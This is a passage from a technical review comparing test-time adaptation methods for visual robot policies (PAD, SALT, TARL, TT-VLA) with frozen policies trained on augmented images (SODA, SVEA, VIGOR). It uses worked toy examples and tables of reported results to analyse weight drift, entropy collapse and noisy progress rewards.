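The imaginary agent on a line shows one way this could happen. Suppose its image now has two pixels, both equal to its position $x$, and its encoder adds them up:

$$z = w_1 o_1 + w_2 o_2, \qquad o_1 = o_2 = x .$$

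After training, both weights are 0.5, so $z = x$ and the agent stops at its target of 1. The inverse model stays fixed. If dirt covers the first pixel, that pixel reads 0 and gives $w_1$ no gradient, so only $w_2$ changes. When somebody wipes the dirt off, both weights receive equal gradients, so they fall by the same amount.

| Scene | Stops at, before update | $w_1$ after update | $w_2$ after update | Stops at, after update |
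|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels clean | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| First pixel covered | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both clean again | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Second pixel covered | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Every adaptation succeeds and returns the auxiliary loss to zero. But back in its original scene, the agent depends less on the first pixel than it did before. Covering the second pixel then sends it to 4, whereas with its original weights it would have stopped at 2. $w_1$ halves again each time dirt covers the first pixel and then leaves it.

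A test in the original scene would not reveal this weakness, because the agent still performs perfectly there. The auxiliary loss determines only the sum of the two weights, so different pairs of weights can fit it equally well, and a real encoder has far more such combinations.

### Resetting the weights

Restoring the trained weights before each episode removes this kind of drift completely, but the robot then has to adapt again every time, even if the scene has not changed since the last episode.

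In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of resetting more often than that. Their method, SALT, applies to policies that plan many actions at once. One such policy, SmolVLA, predicts 50 actions, carries out eight and then plans again from a new image. If the camera image blurs between two plans, the 42 unused actions were predicted from a clean image. SALT trains the policy to reproduce those actions from the blurred image, and later uses the adapted policy's own unused actions as training targets in the same way.

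Across five kinds of image corruption on ten simulated manipulation tasks, the frozen policy succeeded in 43.9% of episodes. SALT reached 53.2% when it kept its updates until the end of the episode, but only 45.0% when it restored the original weights before each new plan. Most of the benefit therefore came from accumulating updates, as with PAD.

SALT resets the weights before every episode, and its results suggest that this could reduce success in a long deployment. When the corruption was present from the first image, SALT had no clean plan to learn from, and updates hardly changed the success rate (32.5% without them and 32.9% with them). A robot whose lens stays dirty overnight would also start the next day without a clean plan. Keeping the weights might help it, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

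The only direct comparison between resetting after each episode and carrying updates across episodes comes from a student project, *Adapting PAD to Trifinger Robotic Manipulation in CausalWorld* (St-Aubin, 2025). St-Aubin trained a simulated three-fingered robot to reach fixed points and then moved the points. The agent received numerical measurements instead of images. When the goals were three centimetres from their old positions, the success rate was 10% without updates, 40% with updates and a reset after each episode, and 60% with updates that continued across ten episodes.

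This is weak evidence for keeping the updates. Each result comes from three training runs, and the goal stayed the same through all ten episodes, so the agent never faced a sequence of changes. The average rewards at that distance were almost equal (228, 230 and 227), and the agent that succeeded most often had the lowest. The large differences in success may only reflect small movements around the success threshold.

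### Limiting what the updates can change

St-Aubin reports that updating the whole encoder was unstable and made the agent forget, without giving figures for it. The project therefore updated only the normalization layers. Such a layer rescales its inputs $h$ to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $b$ to each feature:

$$\gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + b .$$

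Updating only $\gamma$ and $b$ can strengthen, weaken or shift a feature but cannot build a new one from different parts of the image. In the two-pixel example, an agent that could change only a common scale for both pixels would double it when dirt covers one and halve it afterwards, with no lasting effect. This restriction also limits the changes the agent can correct. A common scale can compensate for dimmer light, but rescaling features cannot generally undo a camera movement.

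Lee and colleagues directly limit the size of the change. They decompose selected weight matrices in the part of the network that generates actions, and let updates multiply each singular value (the strength of one direction in the matrix) by a factor between about 0.86 and 1.16. The steps are large enough to reach these limits in one update, but further updates cannot move the policy beyond them.

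Lowering the learning rate is the simplest precaution, but the right rate varies between networks. *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) compared learning rates for the image encoder of a robot-hand policy. Low rates made precise alignment of objects more successful, and higher rates made it less successful. That system learned from demonstrations, which give a more direct signal than an auxiliary loss. When Lee and colleagues tested a method that matches feature statistics, a learning rate that suited SmolVLA made another model, GR00T N1.7, fail in every clean episode, and they had to divide the rate by 100.

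A bad objective can do harm even at a small learning rate. For the maze experiments, Hansen and colleagues list a test-time rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the training rate. At that rate, 250 updates move each weight by at most a few thousandths. If the inverse-dynamics agents used the same setting, changes this small were enough to ruin their performance.

Engineers can also penalize departures from the original policy. With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared change in the weights, the two-pixel agent would return exactly to its trained weights once both pixels were clean, but it would not adapt fully while one was covered. With $\lambda = 1$ and the auxiliary loss measured per unit of mean squared action, $w_2$ would rise only to 0.75, and the agent would stop at 1.33.

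Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, measured this drawback on simulated four-legged robots that use body sensors instead of images. They updated the policy to increase the return predicted by a frozen critic, a network that learns during training to predict the reward from an action. With a four-kilogram weight on one leg, the return was 16.8 without a penalty and fell steadily to 15.6 as the penalty grew. A robot with no adaptation scored 15.3 in a separate comparison, so the strongest penalty removed most of the gain. Results were similar with five kilograms.

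The penalty may have been unnecessary there, because the robots showed no sign of forgetting. Alfarra and colleagues increased the weight step by step while the policy kept adapting. When they then removed the weight and held the adapted policy fixed, it immediately matched the original policy on flat ground. This is the clearest test of successive changes among these studies, but the changes were physical and grew in one direction. The critic's prediction is also closer to the task than an inverse-dynamics loss, so the result is little reassurance about PAD, and the two-pixel agent would have passed the same test.

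*Test-time Adapted Reinforcement Learning with Action Entropy Regularization* (2025) combines two of these safeguards. To limit overfitting and the build-up of errors, its method updates only normalization layers and penalizes divergence from the original policy.

Freezing the encoder prevents its features from drifting. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) freezes both the encoder and the network that predicts rewards. It updates only the model of how the robot moves, and retrains the policy on simulated experience from that model. This method suits adapting to a damaged joint, but the frozen encoder cannot correct for a change in the images.

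### Detecting harm without reward

All these limits would matter less if a robot could tell when its updates had begun to make its policy worse. The auxiliary loss can fall while the policy gets worse, so it is not a reliable warning. Yoneda and colleagues also found that the return under ILA does not improve steadily with further updates, so stopping after a fixed number of updates is not safe either.

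SALT has a gate that starts the updates when the visual features change from one plan to the next by more than a threshold set on ordinary episodes. With SmolVLA, the gate opened in 26.5% of clean episodes. With GR00T N1.7, it stayed closed throughout 246 of 1,000 corrupted episodes, mostly those with motion blur or fog. The false alarms on clean episodes did little damage, as success on clean images stayed within one percentage point of the frozen policy's.

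However, the gate opens in response to a change in the images, not a decline in performance, and it stays open until the episode ends. In one set of tasks with Gaussian blur, GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 87% of episodes without SALT and 81% with it. The drop may be due to chance, but even if the drop were real, the gate would not have stopped the updates.

A frozen critic comes closer to measuring performance because it estimates the return itself. Alfarra and colleagues use the critic to train the policy and do not test it as an alarm. It would be a poor alarm in their system because the updates raise its estimate whether or not the robot walks better. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation may suffer if the critic is badly calibrated in the new conditions.

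PAD's updates do not use a critic, so a PAD agent could in principle use a critic's value estimates as an independent check. But after a visual shift, the critic would receive misleading features, just as the policy does. In dim light, the original one-pixel agent stops in the wrong place, where its feature has the same value it normally has at the goal. A critic that uses this feature would therefore give its highest estimate there. A frozen reward predictor has the same weakness.

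Engineers could instead occasionally run the adapted policy in the simulator, where rewards are available. This would expose some kinds of forgetting, but it would also make some correct adaptations look like damage. For example, the one-pixel agent needs an encoder weight of 2 in dim light, but with that weight it stops at 0.5 in the normal scene.

None of these systems has a tested rule for stopping the updates when they start to reduce task performance. Occasional human checks would be more reliable, though some of the appeal of these systems is that they learn without feedback. If updates had lowered a robot's success rate from 90% to 70%, a person would need to score about 60 episodes with updates and 60 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

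## Frozen policies trained to ignore visual change

The main alternative to test-time adaptation is to train a policy on altered images until its features hardly depend on appearance, then deploy it with fixed weights. The robot spends no extra computation on learning, and because new images can't change the weights, it needs no rule for stopping harmful updates. Engineers can also test the exact network that will run, whereas an adapting policy may behave differently next week. The drawback is that all the preparation happens before anyone has seen the new scene.

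### How SODA trains the encoder

Data augmentation means altering training images at random. Reinforcement learning on heavily altered images is often slow or unstable, so Soft Data Augmentation (SODA), which Hansen and Wang introduced with their benchmark in 2020, trains the policy on images altered only by mild random cropping. A separate loss trains the encoder to produce similar features for an image and its heavily altered version.

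After every two reinforcement-learning updates, SODA makes one update on this loss:

1. It draws 256 stored images and makes an altered copy $\tilde o$ of each image $o$.
2. The encoder $F$ and a small network $g$ reduce the altered copy to 100 numbers. From these, another small network $h$ predicts the 100 numbers that belong to the clean image.
3. Slow-moving copies of the encoder and of $g$, written $\bar F$ and $\bar g$, compute the target from the clean image.
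4. A gradient step on $F$, $g$ and $h$ reduces the distance between prediction and target, after scaling both to length 1:

$$L_{\text{SODA}} = \left\lVert \frac{\hat y}{\lVert \hat y \rVert} - \frac{y^*}{\lVert y^* \rVert} \right\rVert^2, \qquad \hat y = h(g(F(\tilde o))), \quad y^* = \bar g(\bar F(o)).$$

5. The slow copies move 0.5% of the way towards the current weights.

Only the encoder and the policy head run after deployment.

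Hansen and Wang tried two ways of altering the camera images. Random overlay blends each image equally with a photograph from Places, a collection of 1.8 million scenes. Random convolution passes the image through a filter layer with random weights, which changes its colours and textures.

With convolutions, agents scored much higher when the altered images were kept out of the reward objective. On the easy video backgrounds, SODA, which keeps them out, averaged 583 over five tasks, while agents that learned their policy directly from images with the same convolutions averaged 277. SAC agents trained only on cropped images averaged 521.

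### SODA against PAD

The table gives returns on the hard colour and easy video tests. SODA's figures are means and standard deviations over five training runs. PAD's figures are identical to those in the 2020 PAD study, which used ten runs.

| Test and task | PAD | SODA, overlays | SODA, convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours: walker, walk | 468 ± 47 | 692 ± 68 | 697 ± 66 |
| Colours: walker, stand | 797 ± 46 | 893 ± 12 | 930 ± 12 |
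| Colours: cartpole, swing up | 630 ± 63 | 805 ± 28 | 831 ± 21 |
| Colours: ball in cup, catch | 563 ± 50 | 949 ± 19 | 892 ± 37 |
| Colours: finger, spin | 803 ± 72 | 793 ± 128 | 901 ± 51 |
| Videos: walker, walk | 717 ± 79 | 768 ± 38 | 635 ± 48 |
| Videos: walker, stand | 935 ± 20 | 955 ± 13 | 903 ± 56 |
| Videos: cartpole, swing up | 521 ± 76 | 758 ± 62 | 474 ± 143 |
| Videos: ball in cup, catch | 436 ± 55 | 875 ± 56 | 539 ± 111 |
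| Videos: finger, spin | 691 ± 80 | 695 ± 97 | 363 ± 185 |

SODA with overlays has a higher average than PAD in nine of the ten comparisons, but not all of these leads are convincing. With new colours, its lead is larger than the spread between runs on every task except finger-spin, where PAD is ahead by 10 points. With videos, only the leads on cartpole and ball-in-cup are clearly larger than the spread, and the two methods are nearly level on finger-spin.

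Still, SODA's training loss raised scores far more than PAD's test-time updates did. On these five tasks, PAD's updates raised the average by 60 points with new colours and 50 with videos. SODA with overlays scored 258 points higher with new colours and 289 higher with videos than agents trained only on cropped images.

The gap was wider on the hard videos. PAD scored 93 on walker-walk, 278 on walker-stand and 123 on cartpole, while SODA scored 381, 771 and 429 on the same tasks. Neither method solved walker-walk or cartpole on these videos.

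SODA's results are stronger evidence of robustness to unforeseen change when the tests look less like its training augmentations. Hansen and Wang point out that the overlays look very little like the recoloured scenes, so the colour results are good evidence that the training carries over to other kinds of change. The video results are weaker evidence, because the overlays and the test backgrounds both add natural scenery to the image.

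SODA did worse when its training augmentation fit the test less well. Trained with convolutions, which alter colours and textures, it averaged 850 on the colour test but 583 on the videos, where it scored lower than PAD on four of the five tasks. Hansen and Wang conjecture that convolutions cover fewer kinds of variation than overlays do.

The overlays themselves also account for more than half of SODA's lead over PAD on the videos. SAC agents that learned their policy directly from overlaid images, without SODA's separate loss, averaged 743, compared with 660 for PAD and 810 for SODA. Training with overlays requires a large collection of photographs.

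On the simulated pushing task, Hansen and Wang varied the camera, lighting and textures as well as the colours or background. SODA with overlays earned a return of 18.0 with new colours and 13.9 with video backgrounds, compared with 7.2 and 0.9 for plain SAC. SODA with convolutions did worse than plain SAC, earning 1.4 and −4.5. This test did not include PAD.

### How SVEA stabilizes value learning

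SODA keeps altered images out of reinforcement learning. In *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) looked for a safe way to use them there. Algorithms such as SAC learn a value function $Q(o, a)$, which estimates the future return after seeing image $o$ and taking action $a$. Training moves each estimate towards a target that combines the reward just received with the estimated value of the next image.

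Random changes to the next image make this target noisy, and the noise spreads because later targets depend on the same estimates. Altered images can also dominate the gradient and make the estimates worse even for clean images. The group's method, SVEA, therefore computes the target $q_t$ from the clean next image and fits it to both versions of the current one:

$$q_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar Q(o_{t+1}, a'), \qquad L = \tfrac12 \big(Q(o_t, a_t) - q_t\big)^2 + \tfrac12 \big(Q(\tilde o_t, a_t) - q_t\big)^2 .$$

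Here $r_t$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is a discount factor and $\bar Q$ is a slow-moving copy of the value function. The policy head trains only on clean images, but it also benefits from the altered ones because it shares the encoder.

With overlays, SVEA averaged 889 on the colour test and 848 on the easy videos, ahead of SODA on both. It has no auxiliary network, so it takes less computation to train than SODA or PAD. In simulated pushing with a changed camera, colours, lighting and background, SVEA trained with convolutions succeeded in 48% of attempts, compared with 26% for an agent trained on slightly shifted images. SVEA's success rate was 72% in the training scene, so the visual changes reduced it by a third.

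### Training-time methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended the same idea to world models. Park and colleagues' VIGOR overlays photographs on half of each training batch. The forward model must predict the clean scene's next features even from an overlaid image, and a loss adapted from SODA keeps the encoder from drifting. The split matters, as agents trained with strong augmentation on the whole batch reached only 48% of VIGOR's return in a two-task test.

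Park and colleagues tested nine kinds of agent under seven kinds of visual change, with ten seeds each. On six DeepMind Control tasks, VIGOR, the newest method, averaged 778, only about 7% more than the 726 averaged by SVEA, which dates from 2021. The gap was much wider on four simulated manipulation tasks, where VIGOR averaged 132 and SVEA 83. But on two of these tasks, opening a door and inserting a peg, VIGOR's average return fell from 332 under easy changes to 146 under extreme ones.

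Engineers can try to cover more kinds of visual change by mixing augmentations. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) combines several so that the policy does not become robust to just one. *DeGuV* (2025), which uses depth to guide its policy, notes that augmentation makes training less efficient because the agent has to learn from a larger range of images.

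Pretrained encoders get their breadth from large image collections instead. *Patch Policy* (2026) uses DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and gives the policy separate features for each patch of the image. A robot arm with this policy picked up 87% of objects it had not seen in training, compared with 79% for an earlier policy that pools the whole image into one set of features. The test had 100 trials, so the difference could be due to chance. Handling new objects is also a different problem from handling new lighting.

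Other systems remove the irrelevant parts of the image. *Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning with Segment Anything Model* (2023) uses a segmentation network trained on more than 11 million images to keep only the objects the task needs. *PEEK* (2025) similarly masks a robot's images and also draws a path on them. These policies depend on the mask staying correct in the new scene. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that methods that learn where to look often find the right regions in clean images but struggle with altered images.

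Frozen policies also handle some unfamiliar changes better than others. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) puts an image-correcting network in front of a controller and freezes both. On six kinds of corruption held out from training, the average return over eight tasks ranged from 536 with defocus blur to 744 with shot noise. One task's return was 325 with defocus blur and at least 889 with each of the other five corruptions. A high average over several corruptions can therefore hide a large drop in performance on one of them.

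Newer benchmarks make such gaps easier to find. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple two-dimensional platform game in which one visual property can be changed at a time, and defines 34 pairs of training and test scenes. Changes to the background or lighting often made a standard agent fail, while changes to the character's appearance did much less harm. In some scenes the agent kept moving forward but no longer completed the task, so its return understated the failure.

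### Direct comparisons with adaptation

*Dream to Generalize* (2025) presents Dr. G, a frozen world-model agent, and compares it with PAD and SODA. In a table compiled by Zhou and colleagues, Dr. G scores 635 to PAD's 130 on ball-in-cup, 545 to 123 on cartpole and 782 to 108 on walker-walk, all with hard videos. Park and colleagues compare VIGOR only with other frozen agents because their test allows no data from the new scene.

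In the broadest recent comparison, a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues, frozen policies scored well above reward-free SCMA on the hard videos. With a moving camera, the frozen SGQN policy averaged 815, over 100 points more than either PAD or MoVie. MoVie won on three of the five tasks but failed on cartpole.

Reward-free SCMA outscored SGQN 312 to 276 when a grey rectangle covered a quarter of the image. SGQN had trained on overlaid photographs, which veil the scene but never completely hide part of it, so adaptation should help with an unforeseen change like this. But the margin is small, SCMA won on only three of the five tasks, and both scores are poor.

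Even when SCMA used rewards and half a million steps in the new scene, it scored best in only half of the simulated manipulation tests, and frozen policies scored best in the rest.

### Which changes a fixed encoder can absorb

The agent on a line shows where augmentation runs out. Suppose engineers train its encoder to output the position $x$ in both full and half brightness, which occur equally often. If $b$ is the brightness, the image is $o = bx$ and the weight with the smallest squared error is

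$$w = \frac{\mathbb{E}[b]}{\mathbb{E}[b^2]} = \frac{0.75}{0.625} = 1.2 .$$

In dim light, the frozen agent now stops at 1.67, closer to its target of 1 than the 2 it reached without augmentation. But in normal light it stops at 0.83, when it previously stopped at 1. More training would not help, because a pixel value of 0.5 can mean $x = 0.5$ in full light or $x = 1$ in half light. An adapting agent can tell the difference by observing how much the image changes when it moves, if the physics has stayed the same. A frozen policy with a memory could learn to do this too, but only if it encountered both brightness levels in training.

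If a second pixel always shows a white marker, its value is $b$. An encoder that divides the first pixel by the marker recovers $x$ at any brightness, so the frozen agent heads for the right place from its first step. The frozen agent can also do better than PAD in some cases, such as when the brightness is offset. PAD would not respond to the offset, but an encoder trained on such offsets could measure the error from the marker and subtract it.

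Augmentation is therefore the better choice when engineers can foresee the type of change and each image contains enough information to undo it. Coloured lights and moving scenery usually meet both conditions. Adaptation has an advantage when the change is outside the training range, or when only the effects of the robot's own actions reveal it. Even then, it has to find the right correction without reward, which PAD and SCMA often failed to do.

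The two approaches can also be combined, since ILA recovered most of the return that SVEA agents lost to a new background.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

SODA outperforms PAD, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing the policy because the two encoders were trained differently. SODA's training used photographs, and PAD's used an inverse dynamics task. A better test would train agents with and without photograph overlays, give them all the same inverse dynamics task, and run each one with and without test-time updates. This would show how much the updates add once the encoder has had the best available training. The ILA experiment comes close because it compares the same SVEA agents before and after adaptation.

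ILA and SCMA learn from data collected in the new scene before they are evaluated, while the frozen agent gets none. For an equal comparison, researchers could continue training the frozen agent's policy in the simulator, where rewards are available, using the same images as overlays. If that worked as well as ILA or SCMA, there would be little reason to update a policy without rewards when there is time to prepare.

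A comparison of augmentation and adaptation should count the computation used in both training and deployment. Augmentation requires extra computation only once, before deployment, while adaptation requires it in every new scene and may also delay each of a robot's actions. Giving both methods the same total computation would therefore require specifying how many scenes the robot will visit.

The visual changes in the test also need to range from ones that closely match the training augmentations to ones unlike any of them, and researchers should choose these test changes before training. A benchmark that changes one visual property at a time, such as *KAGE-Bench*, would suit this well. Researchers would also have to choose the learning rate and number of updates without looking at returns in the test scenes.

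## Updating a robot policy on its own confidence or on estimated progress

PAD, MoVie and AdaJEPA train on a prediction about images or actions, but a better prediction does not always lead to better behaviour. Two recent methods use signals directly related to the policy's choice of actions. Test-time Adapted Reinforcement Learning (TARL) makes the policy more certain of its actions, and TT-VLA rewards actions that seem to bring the task closer to completion.

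### Making the policy more certain

TARL's idea comes from image recognition. *Tent* (2020) adapts a trained classifier by minimizing the entropy of its predictions, which is low when one label has nearly all the probability. *Tent* argues that self-supervised tasks have no direct relation to the main task, whereas entropy is computed from the main task's own output.

*Test-time Adapted Reinforcement Learning with Action Entropy Regularization*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, applies this to policies trained on a fixed set of recorded experience. Such a policy can meet situations after deployment that the recordings did not cover, and its choices there may be unreliable. With discrete actions, TARL minimizes the entropy of the action probabilities:

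$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid o) \log \pi(a \mid o).$$

With continuous actions, the policy outputs a normal distribution, and TARL reduces its entropy. This entropy is $\tfrac12 \log(2\pi e \sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, so it depends on the spread of the actions but not on their mean.

TARL limits drift by updating only the layer-normalization weights and constraining how far the policy's action probabilities move from their original values, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

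The tests covered Atari games and D4RL, a collection of recorded control data. On one D4RL task, where a simulated one-legged robot hops forward, TARL's return was 13.6% higher than that of CQL, a standard algorithm for learning from recordings. This is the only result highlighted in the abstract, so the typical gain may well be smaller.

The hopping robot's policy receives numerical measurements of its body, not images. TARL's Atari policies probably receive stacked greyscale frames, which *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as standard for Atari agents. However, TARL targets the gap between recorded and live experience, so its results are not evidence that it can handle new lighting or a new background.

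### How a wrong preference grows

Entropy is zero for any policy that always picks the same action in a given situation, whether or not the action is right. Suppose a robot can move left or right, and let $p$ be the probability of moving left. With $u = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$, a gradient step on the entropy gives

$$u \leftarrow u + \eta\, u\, p\,(1-p).$$

The step makes a positive $u$ larger and a negative $u$ more negative, so it always strengthens the policy's existing preference. Its inner product with the task gradient is positive only if the preferred action is the right one. The step is largest when the policy gives its preferred action a probability of about 82%, and it vanishes when both actions are equally likely, which is when adaptation would be most useful.

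If a visual shift makes the robot favour left with 70% probability when the disc is on the right, it still moves right 30% of the time. Repeated updates that increase the policy's confidence reduce that 30% towards zero. If the robot always takes its most probable action, it already moves left every time, so greater certainty about this image doesn't change what it does there. The update can then affect behaviour only by changing the robot's actions on other images, which the same weights process. With continuous actions, an arm that aims five centimetres to the left of the disc would learn to aim there more consistently.

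A penalty on the KL divergence can limit this effect but not reverse it. Suppose the loss is the entropy plus $\lambda$ times the divergence of the new policy from the original $\pi_0$, and the updates can set the probabilities for each image freely. For $\lambda > 1$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid o) \propto \pi_0(a \mid o)^{\lambda/(\lambda - 1)} .$$

With $\lambda = 2$, the 70% preference for left rises to 84%, and with $\lambda$ at 1 or below, it rises to 100%. A stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to its original preference, which is also wrong.

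Han, Na and Hwang report in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* that entropy minimization often makes image classifiers predict the same class for every image. A policy that failed this way would take the same action in every situation, much as a policy head does when it receives constant features.

Alfarra and colleagues found Tent ineffective for legged robots on rocky ground. They treat the policy as deterministic, so the result may not apply to a policy that samples its actions. Their own method guards against overconfidence by favouring actions for which the critic's predicted return is less certain. It raised the return in all six conditions they tested, by 0.5 to 1.6 points on returns between 9 and 20.

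### Rewarding estimated progress

TT-VLA adapts vision-language-action models, which follow written instructions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, released it in January 2026, and Liu and colleagues presented it at the language-processing conference ACL that July. It works as follows:

1. The policy samples an action $a_t$ and the robot carries it out.
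2. VLAC, a separate pretrained model with frozen weights, takes the instruction and the images so far and estimates the task's progress $p_t$, from 0 to 1.
3. The reward is the change in that estimate, $r_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$.
4. After every eight actions, the method makes one update to the policy and discards the stored steps.

The update follows proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It maximizes

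$$\sum_t \min\big(\rho_t r_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, r_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)} .$$

Clipping is meant to stop the policy from changing too much in one update. In the published pseudocode, however, each batch gets a single gradient step, and at that point the new and old policies are still identical. Every ratio $\rho_t$ is therefore 1, clipping has no effect, and the gradient is simply

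$$\sum_t r_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t).$$

The updates make an action more likely if estimated progress rose after it and less likely if progress fell. They change only small matrices added to the policy (LoRA), and each episode starts again from the original policy.

Ordinary PPO also learns a value function to account for later rewards. Liu and colleagues leave it out because one episode provides too little data to train it. They also prove that the learning signal vanishes if the value function always equals the remaining progress. Under that assumption, the robot is expected to finish the task from every state, so no action is better than another. A value function that reflected the likelihood of failure would still provide a signal.

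Counting only the immediate change can penalize some useful actions that look like setbacks, such as putting down a poorly gripped object to grasp it again. Still, on a task with an unfamiliar table, OpenVLA succeeded in 57.1% of trials with the immediate reward and 55.0% with a standard estimate that includes later rewards.

### Success under visual change

The simulated tests used a robot arm that picks up an object and places it on a plate or other receptacle. Liu and colleagues changed the table surface, projected shifting textures onto the objects and arm, or blended shifting textures into the whole image. They tested four models, one of which, OpenVLA-RL, is OpenVLA with further reinforcement learning before deployment. The table gives success rates without and with adaptation, each from 240 trials. (For Nora and OpenVLA on the new table, the published unadapted scores disagree with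 the published gains and averages, so the table uses the values those imply.)

| Visual change | Nora | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-RL | TraceVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New table surface | 37.9%, 44.6% | 54.6%, 57.1% | 87.1%, 90.0% | 71.7%, 72.9% |
| Objects and arm, weak texture | 32.5%, 34.6% | 45.4%, 47.1% | 85.0%, 86.3% | 67.1%, 67.5% |
| Objects and arm, strong texture | 19.6%, 20.8% | 28.3%, 31.3% | 64.2%, 65.8% | 45.8%, 46.3% |
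| Whole image, weak texture | 36.7%, 41.7% | 40.8%, 42.9% | 85.8%, 85.8% | 67.1%, 67.9% |
| Whole image, strong texture | 22.9%, 27.1% | 30.0%, 31.3% | 69.2%, 72.1% | 45.8%, 47.1% |
| Average | 29.9%, 33.8% | 39.8%, 41.9% | 78.3%, 80.0% | 59.5%, 60.3% |

The average gain over the four models is 2.1 percentage points. It is about the same for changes in starting positions (2.6 points) and for new objects, receptacles and instructions (2.0 points). TT-VLA therefore seems to improve the policies slightly overall, with no special benefit under a visual shift. Training before deployment helped far more, as OpenVLA-RL without adaptation scored 38 points higher than OpenVLA on the visual tests.

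Success also did not fall in any of the 60 combinations of model and task. With gains this small and a standard error of often about three points per score, independent runs would probably have produced more than ten drops by chance. One possible explanation is that the adapted and frozen policies faced the same starting positions, so most trials ended the same way. Another is that the researchers chose settings that suited the test tasks. They list three learning rates and two sizes of LoRA matrices without explaining how they chose among them, and they compared update intervals on three of the test tasks.

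Liu and colleagues tested OpenVLA on a real Franka arm in nine tasks, three of them with new backgrounds, and report that adaptation improved success. Each task had ten trials, so a single trial changes its success rate by ten percentage points. In one example, the gripper carried a banana away from the plate, then turned back and placed it correctly, though the frozen policy might also have recovered from that point.

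The group also tried a signal closer to TARL's. The policy samples eight candidate actions, and those that match the most common one earn a reward. If the policy is choosing between two actions and picks the wrong one 70% of the time, the wrong action wins this vote outright about 81% of the time. Voting lowered OpenVLA's success rate on all three tasks in the comparison, with a drop from 54.6% to 51.4% on the new table. Nora's rose from 37.9% to 39.6% on that table but fell slightly on the other two tasks. All these changes are small enough to be chance. *ECHO* warns that when models vote on their own answers, early mistakes can reinforce themselves.

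### What each signal adds, and what it costs

The inverse dynamics loss contains no information about the goal, and entropy reflects the goal only through the policy's existing preferences. VLAC's progress estimate can add information about the goal because a model separate from the policy compares the images with the instruction. The estimate can therefore show that the robot's preferred action is wrong, which the other two signals cannot.

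But VLAC receives the same altered images as the policy. The reward is the difference between consecutive progress estimates, which cancels a constant error but not random ones. An episode lasts 160 steps and total progress cannot exceed 1, so the average true reward is at most about 0.006 per step. If each estimate had an independent random error of 0.02, the error in the reward would be about 0.028, more than four times as large. Textures that change at every step could plausibly cause such errors, but Liu and colleagues do not report VLAC's accuracy on the altered images.

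A systematic mistake could be worse. If VLAC misidentified another object as the target, it would reward the robot for approaching that object, even if the original policy was heading the right way. Entropy minimization cannot introduce a new preference on the image it trains on, though it can change preferences on other images through the shared weights. A wrong inverse-dynamics gradient can distort the features without favouring any particular action. TT-VLA's reset before each episode at least limits how long a mistake can last.

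Entropy takes the least computation of the three signals because it needs only the action probabilities that the policy already produces. PAD adds a small auxiliary head and a second set of features. Both methods also need a backward pass through the network for each update, even when only the normalization weights change. TT-VLA runs VLAC after every action and updates a model with billions of parameters after every eighth action. Liu and colleagues stress that robots have little time between actions but give no timings. They avoid the approach of EVOLVE-VLA, an earlier method with a progress reward, because it compares several attempts from the same starting point, and a real robot cannot restore its surroundings after each attempt.

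Updating less often can make adaptation practical on a small robot. Alfarra and colleagues updated the policy of a four-legged Unitree Go2 once every 128 steps, using one processor core for the updates. With weights on two of its legs, the robot's average score for matching the commanded velocity was 98.7 out of 150 after four minutes of adaptation, compared with 89.8 without adaptation. Its policy takes 49 sensor values as input, so the updates are far smaller than those of a vision-language-action model.

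TT-VLA also requires the probability of each action. This probability is easy to calculate for OpenVLA, which selects actions from a finite list of tokens, but not for many newer models, which generate actions by gradually removing noise.

### Self-supervised updates for vision-language-action models

No published system from 2025 or 2026 appears to adapt a vision-language-action model with inverse dynamics during deployment, although a robot records all the images and commands this would require. Liu and colleagues argue that self-supervised objectives do not transfer readily to these models, based on a test in which training OpenVLA to better predict the words of its instruction lowered its success on the new table from 54.6% to 52.5%. That objective involves neither the robot's movements nor their effects, so its failure is not evidence against inverse dynamics.

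*VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes several other self-supervised signals used to adapt these models. *TTT-VLA* (2026), a different method from TT-VLA, trains a model both to act and to infer the robot's current state from its inputs. During deployment, it updates only a latent prompt, a set of learned numbers that the network receives alongside the image and instruction. T³VF, which adapts models that predict future images, learns from the difference between the predicted image and the one the robot later sees.

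Ji and colleagues tested prompt updates of the first kind on four simulated manipulation tasks. The model succeeded in 64.1% of trials without adaptation, 63.3% with one prompt adapted to all four tasks, and 66.1% with a separate prompt for each. An update that helps one task can therefore interfere with another, even when the main network stays frozen. VANE keeps eight prompts and combines two of them based on the current image and instruction.

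VANE trains the model to predict the features of a later image from the current image and the planned actions. A separate frozen encoder computes the target features, so they cannot collapse.

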